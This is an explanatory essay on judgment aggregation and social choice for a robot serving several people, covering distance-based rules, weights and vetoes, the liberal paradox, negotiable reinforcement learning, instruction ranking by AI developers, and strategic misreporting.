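Choosing the consistent answers with the lowest total gap is the most widely used distance-based rule in judgment aggregation. Endriss calls it the generalized Kemeny rule, because it becomes Kemeny's method for combining rankings when the propositions are comparisons between two candidates. It never produces a contradiction, because it selects only from consistent answers, and it treats everyone alike. It avoids the List–Pettit impossibility by giving up independence, and with it systematicity. It can end in a tie, as it does for the housemates. They could agree in advance that the robot breaks ties by choosing the outcome it can undo, which would leave the papers on the table.

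Everaere and colleagues think giving up independence is a small loss, because independence prevents a group from looking for the best overall compromise. Their abstract example can be applied to a robot that loads a shelf. Six people say which of five boxes they expect on the shelf, and whether they expect at least one box to stay off it. All six expect exactly four boxes. Two of them leave out the red box, and the other four each leave out a different one of the remaining boxes. Every box therefore has majority support, even though everyone expects at least one to stay off. The consistent answer with the lowest total gap leaves off the red box, which has the least support, at four votes out of six.

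In a second group, four people expect all five boxes on the shelf and two expect an empty shelf. The red box again has four votes out of six, but here the majority answers are consistent, so the box goes on the shelf. A method that decided about each box separately would have to treat the red box the same way in both groups.

The size of each majority matters here. Endriss describes another distance-based rule, the generalized Slater rule, which takes the majority answers first and then finds the consistent set closest to them. For the first group, that rule produces a six-way tie, because leaving off any one of the five boxes changes one majority answer, and so does putting all five on the shelf. The rule doesn't take into account that the red box has four supporters while the others have five.

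### Majority rules and compromise rules

AI researchers developed a similar method, called belief merging, to combine conflicting information from several sources. Unlike most work on judgment aggregation, it doesn't require everyone to answer every question. A person may accept several end states, and their gap is then the distance to the nearest one. If a colleague has no view on the blinds, the position of the blinds adds nothing to their gap.

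Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of four people who own a block of flats together. The owners may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, but the rent will rise if they build two or more. Two owners want all three and don't mind if the rent rises. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase, and doesn't mind whether the pool is built.

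- The sum selects building everything and raising the rent. The gaps are 0, 0, 4 and 1, for a total of 5.
- Leximax selects building only the tennis court or only the car park, with no increase. The gaps are 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6.

The plain maximum ranks leximax's choices best, but it ranks some worse ones equally high. One of these is to build only the tennis court and raise the rent anyway, which leaves all four owners with a gap of 2.

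To compare such rules, Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine conditions that a merging rule should meet. For instance, the result must obey the constraints, and if everyone's views are compatible, the result must be what they all accept. Another condition is that if two groups have some best end states in common, exactly those should be best for the combined group.

The sum and leximax meet all nine conditions, but the maximum fails the condition about joining groups. Suppose the meeting room can only be ready for the film or for the discussion. Under the maximum, a group of one person who expects the film and one who expects the discussion produces a tie. A second group of three people, who all expect the film, chooses the film. The film is the only choice the two groups share, so all five people together should choose it, but the maximum still gives a tie.

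Two more conditions separate rules that follow majorities from rules that seek compromises.

- **Majority:** if enough people with the same view join a group, their view prevails.
- **Arbitration:** if one person prefers C to B, another prefers C to A, and A and B are equally good for the two of them together, then C is better for them than either.

The sum meets the majority condition. Leximax doesn't, because under leximax a thousand people who expect the film can't outweigh one who expects the discussion. With one person on each side, A, B and C all have a sum of 4, so the sum fails the arbitration condition, which requires C to win outright. Leximax meets that condition because C's largest gap is 2, while the largest gap for A and B is 4.

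Botan and colleagues point out that always minimizing the largest gap sometimes means rejecting the majority's answers, even when those answers are consistent. This happens in the meeting room, where a majority expects the film arrangement on every fluent. But the conflict depends on how we measure the gaps. If a person's gap is 0 when they get exactly what they expected and 1 otherwise, both the sum and leximax favor the end state that surprises the fewest people, so they always agree.

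The sum seems right for routine matters, where several small surprises are about as bad as one large one. Leximax is better when a large gap could hurt somebody, for example if a blind colleague has learned where everything in the room is. Both rules give gaps of the same size equal weight, no matter whose they are, and some households and workplaces will want to change that.

Measuring the distance to the nearest acceptable state can also mislead a robot that is uncertain what someone expects. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a couple buying a car. Mary wants one that is small, cheap and not German. Peter is torn between a small, expensive German car and a large, cheap one that isn't German. Most merging rules recommend a cheap non-German car of either size, which is what they would recommend if Peter had already ruled out the German one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez therefore propose confluence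 operators, which find the compromises for each of Peter's options and keep them all. This adds small cars that are either expensive or German, but not both. A robot could use the resulting set of compromises to decide what to ask Peter before it acts.

### How hard the best answer is to find

The housemates have only four consistent sets of answers to compare, but the number can double with each new proposition. Endriss reports that finding the set with the lowest total gap is among the hardest problems in a class called Θ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class can be solved by putting a small number of questions to a hypothetical machine that instantly answers any question in NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies the solution. One such question is "Is there a consistent set of answers with a total gap of at most 300?" With 30 people and 20 propositions,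 the total lies between 0 and 600, so ten questions are enough to find the lowest total by repeatedly halving the range. A real computer may take very long to answer even one. Premise-based voting is much easier when the premises are simple, independent facts, since the robot only has to count the votes on each and work out what follows.

The maximum is in the same class as the sum, but de Haan (2018) shows in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* that some restrictions make the sum easy and leave the maximum as hard as before. If any combination of answers is possible, the sum is trivial, because the majority answer to each question is best. The sum is also easy if each constraint connects only two propositions, as in "if we use this software tool, we must buy the whole package". The housemates' rule connects three propositions, and for constraints of that type the sum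 can be as hard as it is in general.

These results concern the worst cases. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, presents programs that find exact answers under both rules. On real preference data, these programs solved far larger problems than an earlier approach could. A household that disagrees about eight fluents has at most 256 end states, which any computer can easily compare.

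A robot also has to work out which end states it can reach. If it knows what everyone expects, it could adapt the planning method that Sikes and colleagues use for one person. At the end of the plan, the planner would check each fluent and add a penalty for every person whose expectation it contradicts, so the plan with the lowest total penalty would also have the smallest sum of gaps. Adding penalties doesn't work for minimizing the largest individual gap, so the planner could instead look for a plan that leaves nobody with a gap above 0, then above 1, and so on until it finds one.

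### How divided a group is

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement without choosing an end state. Its score for a group is the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. If we treat the housemates' answers to *r* as goals, Ana conflicts with Ben and Chloe, who agree with each other. Two of the three pairs conflict, so the score is two thirds. In the meeting room, 4 of the 10 pairs conflict, so the score is 0.4.

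Kierans and colleagues also allow goals to conflict partially. When they combine several areas of disagreement, they multiply each conflict by the geometric mean of the importance that the two members attach to it. If Ben didn't care at all where the papers went, his conflict with Ana would be multiplied by zero.

The score is two thirds whether the robot bins the papers or leaves them, so the robot can't use it to choose between the two, but it does indicate how much of the gap is unavoidable. For a single yes-or-no fluent, multiplying the score by *n*/2 gives the pairwise lower bound on the total gap. For the papers, the bound is 2/3 × 3/2, or 1, which is exactly the total gap if the robot leaves them on the table. In the meeting room, each of the four fluents contributes 0.4 × 5/2, or 1, so the bound is 4.

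Kierans and colleagues allow groups to include AI agents as well as people. If we counted the robot as a fourth member of the flat, the score would depend on its goal. Three of the six pairs would conflict if it aimed to keep the papers, and four if it aimed to bin them. A robot that chose its goal to minimize the score would keep the papers, but it could reach the same decision by counting the votes on *r*.

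## Giving some people more say

A group may have reason to count some people's gaps for more than others'. A head nurse may be in charge of the other nurses, one housemate may know more about the papers than the rest, or the papers may belong to only one housemate. A robot can give such people more say by ranking them, weighting their gaps, letting them settle particular facts or letting them block particular outcomes. All of these methods violate anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference who gave which answers.

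### Ranks, weights, areas and vetoes

Four of the colleagues in the meeting room expect a film, and the fifth expects a discussion. Suppose the fifth has some privilege, and the robot otherwise minimizes the sum of the gaps.

| Privilege of the fifth colleague | Result | Gap for each of the four | Gap for the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Film | 0 | 4 |
| Top rank | Discussion | 4 | 0 |
| A weight of 3 | Film | 0 | 4 |
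| A weight of 5 | Discussion | 4 | 0 |
| The last word on the lights | Film setup, but with bright lights | 1 | 3 |
| A veto on closing the blinds | Film setup, but with open blinds | 1 | 3 |

Under a strict ranking, the robot makes the top person's gap as small as possible and considers the next person only to break ties between end states. If the fifth colleague has a view on every fluent, nobody else's expectations matter. If they have a view only on the chairs and the lights, the next person in rank decides the blinds and the screen.

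Weights can be just as drastic under the sum, although they look more moderate. On each fluent, the fifth colleague, with a weight of *w*, disagrees with four people who each have a weight of 1. Any weight below 4 therefore changes nothing, while any weight above 4 gives the fifth colleague all four conditions. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose answers on *p*, *q* and *r* tie, the slightest extra weight for one person makes the robot adopt all of that person's answers. Weights have a more gradual effect if the robot minimizes the largest weighted gap. A weight of 3 then gives the fifth colleague three of the four conditions.

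An area of responsibility is a set of facts that one person decides. A veto is weaker, because it lets a person prevent something but not bring it about. If the fifth colleague wanted the blinds closed and the others wanted them open, a veto on closing them would be useless to the fifth colleague. Vetoes need a fallback that nobody can block. If three nurses each vetoed a different ward, the robot would have nowhere to leave the cart. Any number of housemates can have a veto on recycling the papers, since the robot can always leave the papers on the table.

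### When two people each have the last word

Dividing up the questions seems fair if each person settles the one they know most about. Suppose Ana is away, and Ben and Chloe agree that Ben will make the final decision on whether the papers are still needed, and Chloe on whether the instruction covers them.

| | *p*: the papers are finished with | *q*: the instruction covers papers | *r*: the papers end in the recycling bin |
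|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | **Yes** (his area) | No | No |
| Chloe | No | **Yes** (her area) | No |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot recycles the papers, although both people expected it to keep them. Each person has a divergence of 1, which would have been 0 if the robot had left the papers alone.

This is an example of a general problem that Dietrich and List (2007) describe in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. They build on the economist Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that individual rights can conflict with what everyone in a group prefers. In their version of Sen's example, Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read his, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too, because he would enjoy knowing that Prude was offended. Prude would rather neither of them read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has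 been exposed to. So both want Prude to read the book if Lewd does. But if each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, which contradicts what they both want.

Dietrich and List prove that no method always gives consistent answers while meeting three conditions:

- It works for any combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- At least two people each have the last word on at least one proposition.
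- The group accepts whatever all its members accept.

The theorem applies to every connected list of propositions. A list is connected if, for any two propositions on it, there is an answer to each such that either answer alone fits with certain other answers, but the two together do not. On the housemates' list, yes to *p* and yes to *q* each fit with no to *r*, but not together.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Suppose one person gives the first clashing answer, the other person gives the second, and everyone agrees on the rest. The group must accept both clashing answers because each person has the last word on their own, and it must accept the others because they are unanimous, so the group contradicts itself. The proof doesn't use independence, so even a distance-based rule would have the same problem if it respected both last words.

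The result also applies to two departments with no members in common, even if each department gets its way only when all its members agree. It applies to vetoes too, if the group must answer every question and a person can block both a yes and a no, because that person then has the last word. A veto over only one of the two answers is safer. For example, if Ben and Chloe could each block only the recycling, the papers would stay on the table, as both expect.

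### Ways round the paradox

The conflict can be prevented if just one person is willing to defer. If Ben accepted Chloe's view that the instruction covers papers, he would expect the papers to go, and there would be no unanimous expectation for the robot to override. It would also help if Ben had no opinion about matters in Chloe's area, because he then couldn't predict what would happen to the papers without knowing her answer.

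A group could also let different people decide unrelated matters. Ben could decide what the robot does in his bedroom, and Chloe could decide what it does in hers. But Dietrich and List think matters are rarely this separate, since most group decisions involve some interaction between people.

Otherwise, the group has to weaken one of the principles. It could set aside a person's last word whenever it conflicts with something everyone accepts, which would save the papers. The group would still have to decide whether to overrule Ben or Chloe, because keeping the papers means rejecting *p* or *q*. Or it could let individual rights override unanimous views, as Sen favored. One defense of this is that some unanimous views rest on motives that deserve no weight, such as Prude's interest in what Lewd reads.

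When people get the last word because of their expertise, Dietrich and List say that the choice of method depends partly on which is more likely to find the truth. They don't work this out, but it is easy to do for the flat. Suppose Ben is right about *p* and Chloe about *q* 95 percent of the time, while each is right only 60 percent of the time about the other's question. If their errors are independent and each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand, there is an 86 percent chance that both premises hold and that the papers should go. Following each expert on their own question is then more likely to be right than following the prediction they share, unless their reliability on those questions falls below about 78 percent.

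### Weights that follow predictions

The weight given to each person's utilities, the numbers for how much they value each outcome, can change. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights are not enough when people's beliefs differ.

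In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this policy, but no fixed weights on their values produce it. With fairly equal weights the robot always splits the cake, and with very unequal ones it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the color.

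In a Pareto-optimal policy, each person's weight has to change as the robot makes observations:

new weight of person *i* ∝ starting weight of *i* × P*ᵢ*(observations | actions)

The last term is the probability that person *i*'s beliefs gave to what the robot has observed, given what it did. Suppose Ana and Chloe start with equal weights. Chloe thought there was a 0.8 probability that the robot would find an unsigned form in the pile, and Ana thought there was a 0.2 probability. If the robot finds one, the ratio of Chloe's weight to Ana's becomes

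(0.5 × 0.8) : (0.5 × 0.2) = 4 : 1

A second observation with the same two predictions would make the weights 16 to 1 in Chloe's favor. If the second observation instead favored Ana by the same margin, the weights would be equal again. The new weights apply to everything the robot does from then on, so Chloe would also get more say over how it arranges the shelves.

Critch's proof shows why the weights behave like probabilities. The robot acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided whether the world works as Ana believes and her wishes count, or works as Chloe believes and Chloe's wishes count. The starting weights are the odds of the coin, and the robot revises them with evidence as it would any other probability. It also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that person.

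*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. The first principal believed that the agent's moves always succeed and wanted it to reach one goal. The second believed that each move fails with a probability of 0.2 and wanted it to reach a different goal. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, which shifted the ratio of the weights about sixfold in the first principal's favor, it turned toward the first principal's goal. In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero and could never recover, because the rule updates weights by multiplying them.

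### Would people accept the result?

Alice and Bob both like the cake policy before they see the cake, but afterwards one of them has nothing. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope that such policies will make people more willing to share a robot or an office assistant instead of each buying their own, but note that people must still be willing to keep to the deal once they know who has won. Desai and colleagues simulated what each principal would expect at every step. When the ice never gave way, the losing principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. They warn that a person in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

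The deal may also not have been a good one. Whatever color the cake is, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20. An onlooker who thinks the probability of red is *x* would value the bet at 30*x* for Alice and 30(1 − *x*) for Bob, and these can't both be more than 20. So no single belief about the color makes the bet better than splitting for both of them. They agree to it only because their beliefs conflict, which makes this another case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. A household that preferred to split the cake would not be making an obvious mistake.

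The result also assumes that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had already looked in the cake box, she should change her mind instead of betting against him. The result doesn't determine the starting weights either. Critch points out that even a policy that serves only one person is Pareto-optimal.

Strangely, being right about facts earns a person more influence over matters of taste. Critch acknowledges that many people consider it a mistake to mix questions about how the world is with questions about what ought to happen. If Chloe was right about the form, the robot has a reason to believe her the next time she says that somebody needs a paper, but no obvious reason to prefer her arrangement of the shelves. A household could use people's track records only for factual questions. It would miss some bets that everyone would have welcomed in advance,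 but it wouldn't have to enforce them.

### How AI developers rank instructions

The companies that train language models mostly rank the parties that direct a model. Anthropic lists three types of principal for Claude: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, which reflects their roles, responsibility and accountability. A person's role in the conversation determines their type, so a developer who uses their own app is both an operator and a user.

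Anthropic says that its ranking of those who direct Claude is "not a strict hierarchy", and its rules also include areas of responsibility and vetoes. Operators can make reasonable decisions about their products without explaining them, and users can make decisions about their own lives. Users can also make Claude more cautious than an operator requires. For example, if an operator allows Claude to swear and a user asks it not to, Claude can comply. Anthropic also has a veto. Claude should obey a genuine request from the company to stop what it is doing, even if it disagrees and says so, because stopping rarely does any harm. For the same reason, a one-way veto is consistent with the papers.

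Ana, Ben and Chloe would all be users, so the three types don't distinguish between them. But operators can adjust how much authority users have. They can give a user up to an operator's level of trust, tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs, or prevent users from changing certain settings. A business could use these powers to give a manager more authority than a trainee.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, a model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mainly forbid dangerous or illegal behavior. They can override the defaults, though some, such as truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI says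 it uses a chain of command because, if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

A chain of this kind settles conflicts between a developer and a user. It doesn't by itself settle conflicts between two users at the same level, but a developer could specify whose instructions count on which questions. If two users each had the final say on connected questions, the liberal paradox could arise.

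### From two sources to five

A written ranking is useful only if models follow it. In October 2026, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava published *Position, Role or Label?*, a study of 14 models that anyone can download and run. They wrote 1,080 tasks with the help of an AI model and collected almost 1.9 million replies. In each task, up to five sources gave incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalize the names in a data file. The sources were an operator, a configuration file, a user, the output of a software tool and a note saved from an earlier session.

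The order of the instructions often mattered more than who gave them. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, this share fell to between 23 and 63 percent. When the operator's line came first and another source contradicted it later, all the Qwen models followed the operator's line less than half the time, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed it. Stating the priorities explicitly didn't make any of the models reliable, even with only two priority levels. In conflicts between two sources, at most 3 percent of the replies that followed one of them mentioned the conflict or hedged.

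Laddha and colleagues also tested whether conflicts between two sources predict what happens with three or five. They would if each source had a fixed strength. A user who won two times out of three against the tool and half the time against the saved note would win two fifths of the three-way conflicts. But results for pairs don't logically determine results for larger groups. For example, a model might follow the first instruction half the time and the last one the other half. Each source would then win half of its two-way conflicts in either position, but with three instructions, the middle one would never win.

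In the study, a ranking based on pairs didn't carry over by itself. Forecasts improved for every model when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the line stating the task. Adding a strength for each source improved them for both gpt-oss models and most versions of Qwen 3.5, but for only 3 of the 10 versions of Qwen 3. A version here is a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

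A model may not have a consistent ranking of instructions. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that a model's priorities can change with the context and can form a circle, in which one instruction beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

The models in the October study are weaker than the best commercial ones, and its sources were mostly files and messages rather than people. Even so, a developer who has checked how a robot handles conflicts between Ana and Ben and between Ben and Chloe should test it with all three.

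### What justifies more say

A designer who has a way to rank people must still decide who deserves the higher rank. Different reasons for giving someone more say also support different kinds of privilege.

**Ownership** is ambiguous here, because Ana might have paid for the robot while the papers belong to Chloe. Owning the robot is a good reason to decide when it runs and who may instruct it, but not what happens to other people's things. Someone who lends a friend a van to move house doesn't gain the right to throw out the friend's furniture. The same question arises between a parent who buys a home robot and a teenager whose room it cleans.

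Responsibility is a reason to give someone more say, as it is in Anthropic's rules. If a head nurse has to answer for a supply cart that goes missing, it would be unfair to let others decide where the cart goes. But this reason applies only to what the person is responsible for, so it gives the head nurse no special say over the lunch menu.

Expertise is a reason to give someone more weight, or the last word, on a question of fact, but only until the robot can check the fact itself.

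**Being affected** by a decision is the reason for what Dietrich and List call liberal rights, which protect each person's private sphere. This reason also applies to stakeholders who aren't principals. The guest who left a letter in the pile can't tell the robot to clear the table, but could reasonably have a veto on throwing the letter away. Because many people are affected by the same decision, giving each of them the last word on some part of it risks causing the paradox. Giving people a veto only on throwing away their own belongings carries much less risk.

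A strong bargaining position may also give someone more say. Critch notes that everyone compares a shared system with the best they could do without it, so a housemate who could easily afford a robot of their own can hold out for a higher starting weight. This explains why the others might agree, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair.

If the papers are Chloe's, she is the person most affected and knows the most about them. Giving her a veto would keep them on the table, and only Ana would be surprised. If the papers are Ana's, neither reason for giving Chloe more say applies, and the robot has much better grounds for recycling them.

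## When people misstate what they expect

The right decision may therefore depend on whose papers they are, and the robot may have only the housemates' word for that. If owners get a veto, anyone who wants to keep the pile could gain by claiming to own it. Every method that acts on stated expectations has this problem, because a false answer may get somebody a better result than a true one.

Asking people for predictions makes it more tempting to misstate them. If the robot tries to match stated predictions, the tenant who has learned to predict a dirty floor gets another week of it by answering honestly, and so has a reason to claim to expect a clean one. This lie is useful because the robot learns from it what the tenant wants. But it also means that a robot that acts on predictions will soon be given statements of what people want instead of what they expect.

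### One false answer

Suppose Ben wants the papers to stay on the table, as he predicts they will. Under premise-based voting, he can get this outcome by denying *p*, even though he believes the papers are finished with.

| | *p*: the papers are finished with | *q*: the instruction covers papers | *r*: the papers end in the recycling bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |
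| Ben falsely denies *p* | No, 1 to 2 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No |
| Chloe falsely denies *q* | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 | No |

Neither Ben nor Chloe needs to know how the others will vote. For someone who wants to keep the papers, saying no to both premises is never worse than an honest answer and is sometimes better. Ana wants the papers gone and already says yes to both, so she has nothing to gain from lying.

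Under conclusion-based voting, Ben simply says no to *r*, which is what he believes, and he and Chloe win by two votes to one.

Ben's lie keeps the papers on the table but leaves the robot with a false answer to *p*. If someone tells it next week to throw out whatever nobody needs, it will leave the papers there, even though Ana and Ben both think nobody needs them anymore.

Choosing the consistent set of answers with the smallest total gap doesn't remove the temptation to answer dishonestly. If everyone answers honestly, three sets tie with a total of 4. If Ben says no to all three propositions, Chloe's answers have the smallest total, 3, and the papers stay.

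### Caring about the reasons or the outcome

In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish opportunities to manipulate a vote from incentives to do so. A person has an opportunity if the group's answer to some proposition differs from theirs and a false report would bring it into line. Whether they have an incentive also depends on what they care about:

- Outcome-oriented people want the group's conclusion to match their own and don't mind what it decides about the premises.
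- Reason-oriented people want the group's answers on the premises to match their own and don't mind what follows.

If Ben were reason-oriented, he would have no reason to deny *p*, because a false vote on a premise can only push the group away from what he believes about it. Premise-based voting is therefore strategy-proof for reason-oriented people, which means none of them can do better by lying. It isn't strategy-proof for outcome-oriented people, as Ben's false answer shows. Conclusion-based voting is strategy-proof for both, but it gives reason-oriented people nothing they want, because the group takes no view on the premises.

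Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect voters to care about reasons, while economists tend to assume that they care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting. They note that people have reason to care about the premises if the answers set precedents. So if Ben knows that a robot will reuse the answer to *p*, he has a reason to be honest about it.

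If everyone is outcome-oriented, then whatever people honestly believe, under each procedure everyone has a way of voting that is at least as good for them as any other, no matter how the rest vote. When people vote in these ways, both procedures produce the same group judgment on the conclusion. Under premise-based voting, everyone gives each premise the answer they would give to *r*, so each premise gets as many yes votes as *r* would have. Ana says yes to both premises, Ben and Chloe say no to both, and the papers stay.

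This equivalence covers only the conclusion. Under premise-based voting, the robot would record that somebody still needs the papers and that the instruction doesn't cover them, although a majority believes the opposite of each. Premise-based voting would also lose its advantage in accuracy, reaching the right outcome only as often as conclusion-based voting.

Lying can also help the whole group. In the case with three premises, all three housemates expect the papers to stay, but under premise-based voting the papers get binned if everyone votes honestly. If Ana denied one of the premises she accepts, everyone would get the outcome they expected.

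### Why no method rules out lying

Dietrich and List prove that when people may hold any complete and consistent views, a method gives nobody an opportunity to manipulate if and only if it is independent and monotonic. An independent method settles each proposition separately, and under a monotonic method, extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. Majority voting on each proposition meets both conditions but can produce contradictory results. Premise-based voting fails independence, because the group's answer to *r* depends on what people say about *p* and *q*.

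An impossibility theorem follows for path-connected lists, such as the housemates' list when people are free to reject the rule linking *r* to *p* and *q*. Suppose a method for such a list meets two of List and Pettit's conditions, universal domain and collective rationality, and that, depending on what people say, it could accept or reject any proposition that isn't trivially true or false. If nobody ever has an opportunity to manipulate the method, it must be a dictatorship.

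Conclusion-based voting removes the incentive to lie by leaving the premises undecided. If the housemates take the linking rule for granted, defaulting to no unless all three say yes also removes it, since none of them can bring the group closer to their own judgments by lying.

But people don't always want the group to agree with their judgments. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because its verdict will determine taxes. The owner would misreport even as dictator. Ben could likewise accept *p* and *q* and still want the papers for the drawings on the back. The default would then reward him for falsely answering no.

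*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) points out that Dietrich and List's standard is very demanding because honesty has to be best for every preference that favors closer matches, even one that puts nearly all the weight on *r*. Premise-based voting does better if people care only about how many of the group's answers differ from theirs. Ben's lie corrects *r* but spoils *p*, so the count is 2 whether or not he lies. In general, a false vote that changes the outcome must spoil at least one premise, and it can correct only one conclusion.

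Another solution is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI models that serve people with different preferences, shows that this method is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. In the flat, it would always give consistent answers and treat everyone alike, but it would also give the papers a one in three chance of being thrown away, which is hard to defend when two of the three people expect them to stay.

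Wojtowicz and colleagues also use a test by which a method is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favorite result from a menu fixed by the other people's answers. Premise-based voting fails this test. Ana's and Chloe's honest answers settle *q* and split on *p*, so Ben's menu contains both binning and keeping the papers. He prefers keeping them, but his honest answer gets them binned.

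### Exaggeration

When people report numbers, they can lie by a little or a lot. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want the flat at 18, 19 and 23 degrees, and each wants the temperature as close to their own figure as possible.

| How the robot chooses | Everyone is honest | Chloe's best lie | Result of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the requests | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Smallest maximum gap | 20.5 | 28 | 23 |
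| Smallest sum of gaps | 19 | None | 19 |

The median, or middle request, gives the smallest sum of gaps, and asking for more heat doesn't change which request is in the middle. The midpoint between the two extreme requests makes the largest gap as small as possible, but Chloe can move it by making her request more extreme. Botan and colleagues prove that judgment aggregation rules that protect the worst-off person, or make the gaps as equal as possible, always fail strategyproofness. A household that chooses such a rule for fairness has to rely more on people's honesty.

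*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about panels of experts who average their estimates. It also shows that the impossibility extends well beyond yes-or-no questions. Except in simple problems, any method that accepts all possible views, treats all people alike and all pairs of issues alike, and always gives a rational result can be manipulated.

An assistant can encourage users to exaggerate even if nobody has designed a voting rule for it. Yang and colleagues warn that a language model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favor requests that are worded assertively. Users who notice this will learn to make every request sound urgent.

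The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one person who misreports strategically can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method for *k* people achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. The paper's own method, which takes a median for each feature of the model's behavior, is approximately strategyproof if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. That condition holds for a thermostat and a lamp but not for *p*, *q* and *r*.

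### Learning from what people do

A robot could watch what people do instead of asking them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person without knowing at first what they want, and learns it from their behavior. With only one person, the robot and the person have the same goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extend the assistance game to several people, each with a private reward function. In the version they analyze, everyone first demonstrates how they would act, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. But each person wants the robot to maximize their own reward, so a demonstration works much like a vote.

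Gibbard's theorem about voting therefore applies. A method is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either limit the result to two options or let one person dictate it. In 1978 he showed that straightforward methods that use chance can only mix rules that have two possible results with rules that leave the choice to one person. A vote on *r* is safe because the papers go either in the bin or on the table. If the robot could also put them in a drawer, a majority or plurality vote would no longer be safe.

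The theorem applies when people care much less about the demonstration than about what the robot does later, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explain in an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

Working out a misleading demonstration is easy. If the robot matches the average of *N* demonstrations, a person should aim for

*N* × (what they want the robot to do) − (the sum of what the others demonstrate)

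The same formula gives Chloe's false temperature as 3 × 23 − 18 − 19 = 32. People can't always demonstrate the exact answer, but Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that quickly finds the closest possible demonstration.

Lying doesn't always help, though. In the earlier paper's simulation, a person moved around a small grid with rewards in different places. An honest demonstration was best if their partner wanted some of the same things, but a misleading one was better if the partner wanted something entirely different.

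### Making honesty pay

Demonstrations can have consequences of their own. If Ben clears the table himself while the robot watches, he has to live with the result. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. Each person then maximizes

*β* × (reward from their own work) + (reward from what the robot does)

where *β* is the importance of their own work relative to the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than *M*, every method is straightforward when *β* is greater than *M*. The reason is easiest to see when each person and the robot take only one action. A false demonstration costs a person at least 1 unit of reward from their own work, which counts *β* times, and the robot can't give them more than *M* in return.

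If rewards can be fractions, *β* must be greater than *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest difference between anyone's best and second-best options. Suppose Ben values leaving the papers on the table at 0.55, putting them in a drawer at 0.40 and binning them at 0.05. Each housemate clears the table once. The robot then copies the most common choice, or picks at random if there is a tie. Ana bins the papers, and Chloe puts them in the drawer.

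| | Ben honestly leaves them on the table | Ben pretends to prefer the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the robot's choice | 0.33 (three-way tie) | 0.40 (the drawer wins) |
| Reward from his own work | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Total if only the robot's choice matters | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Total if both matter equally | 0.88 | 0.80 |

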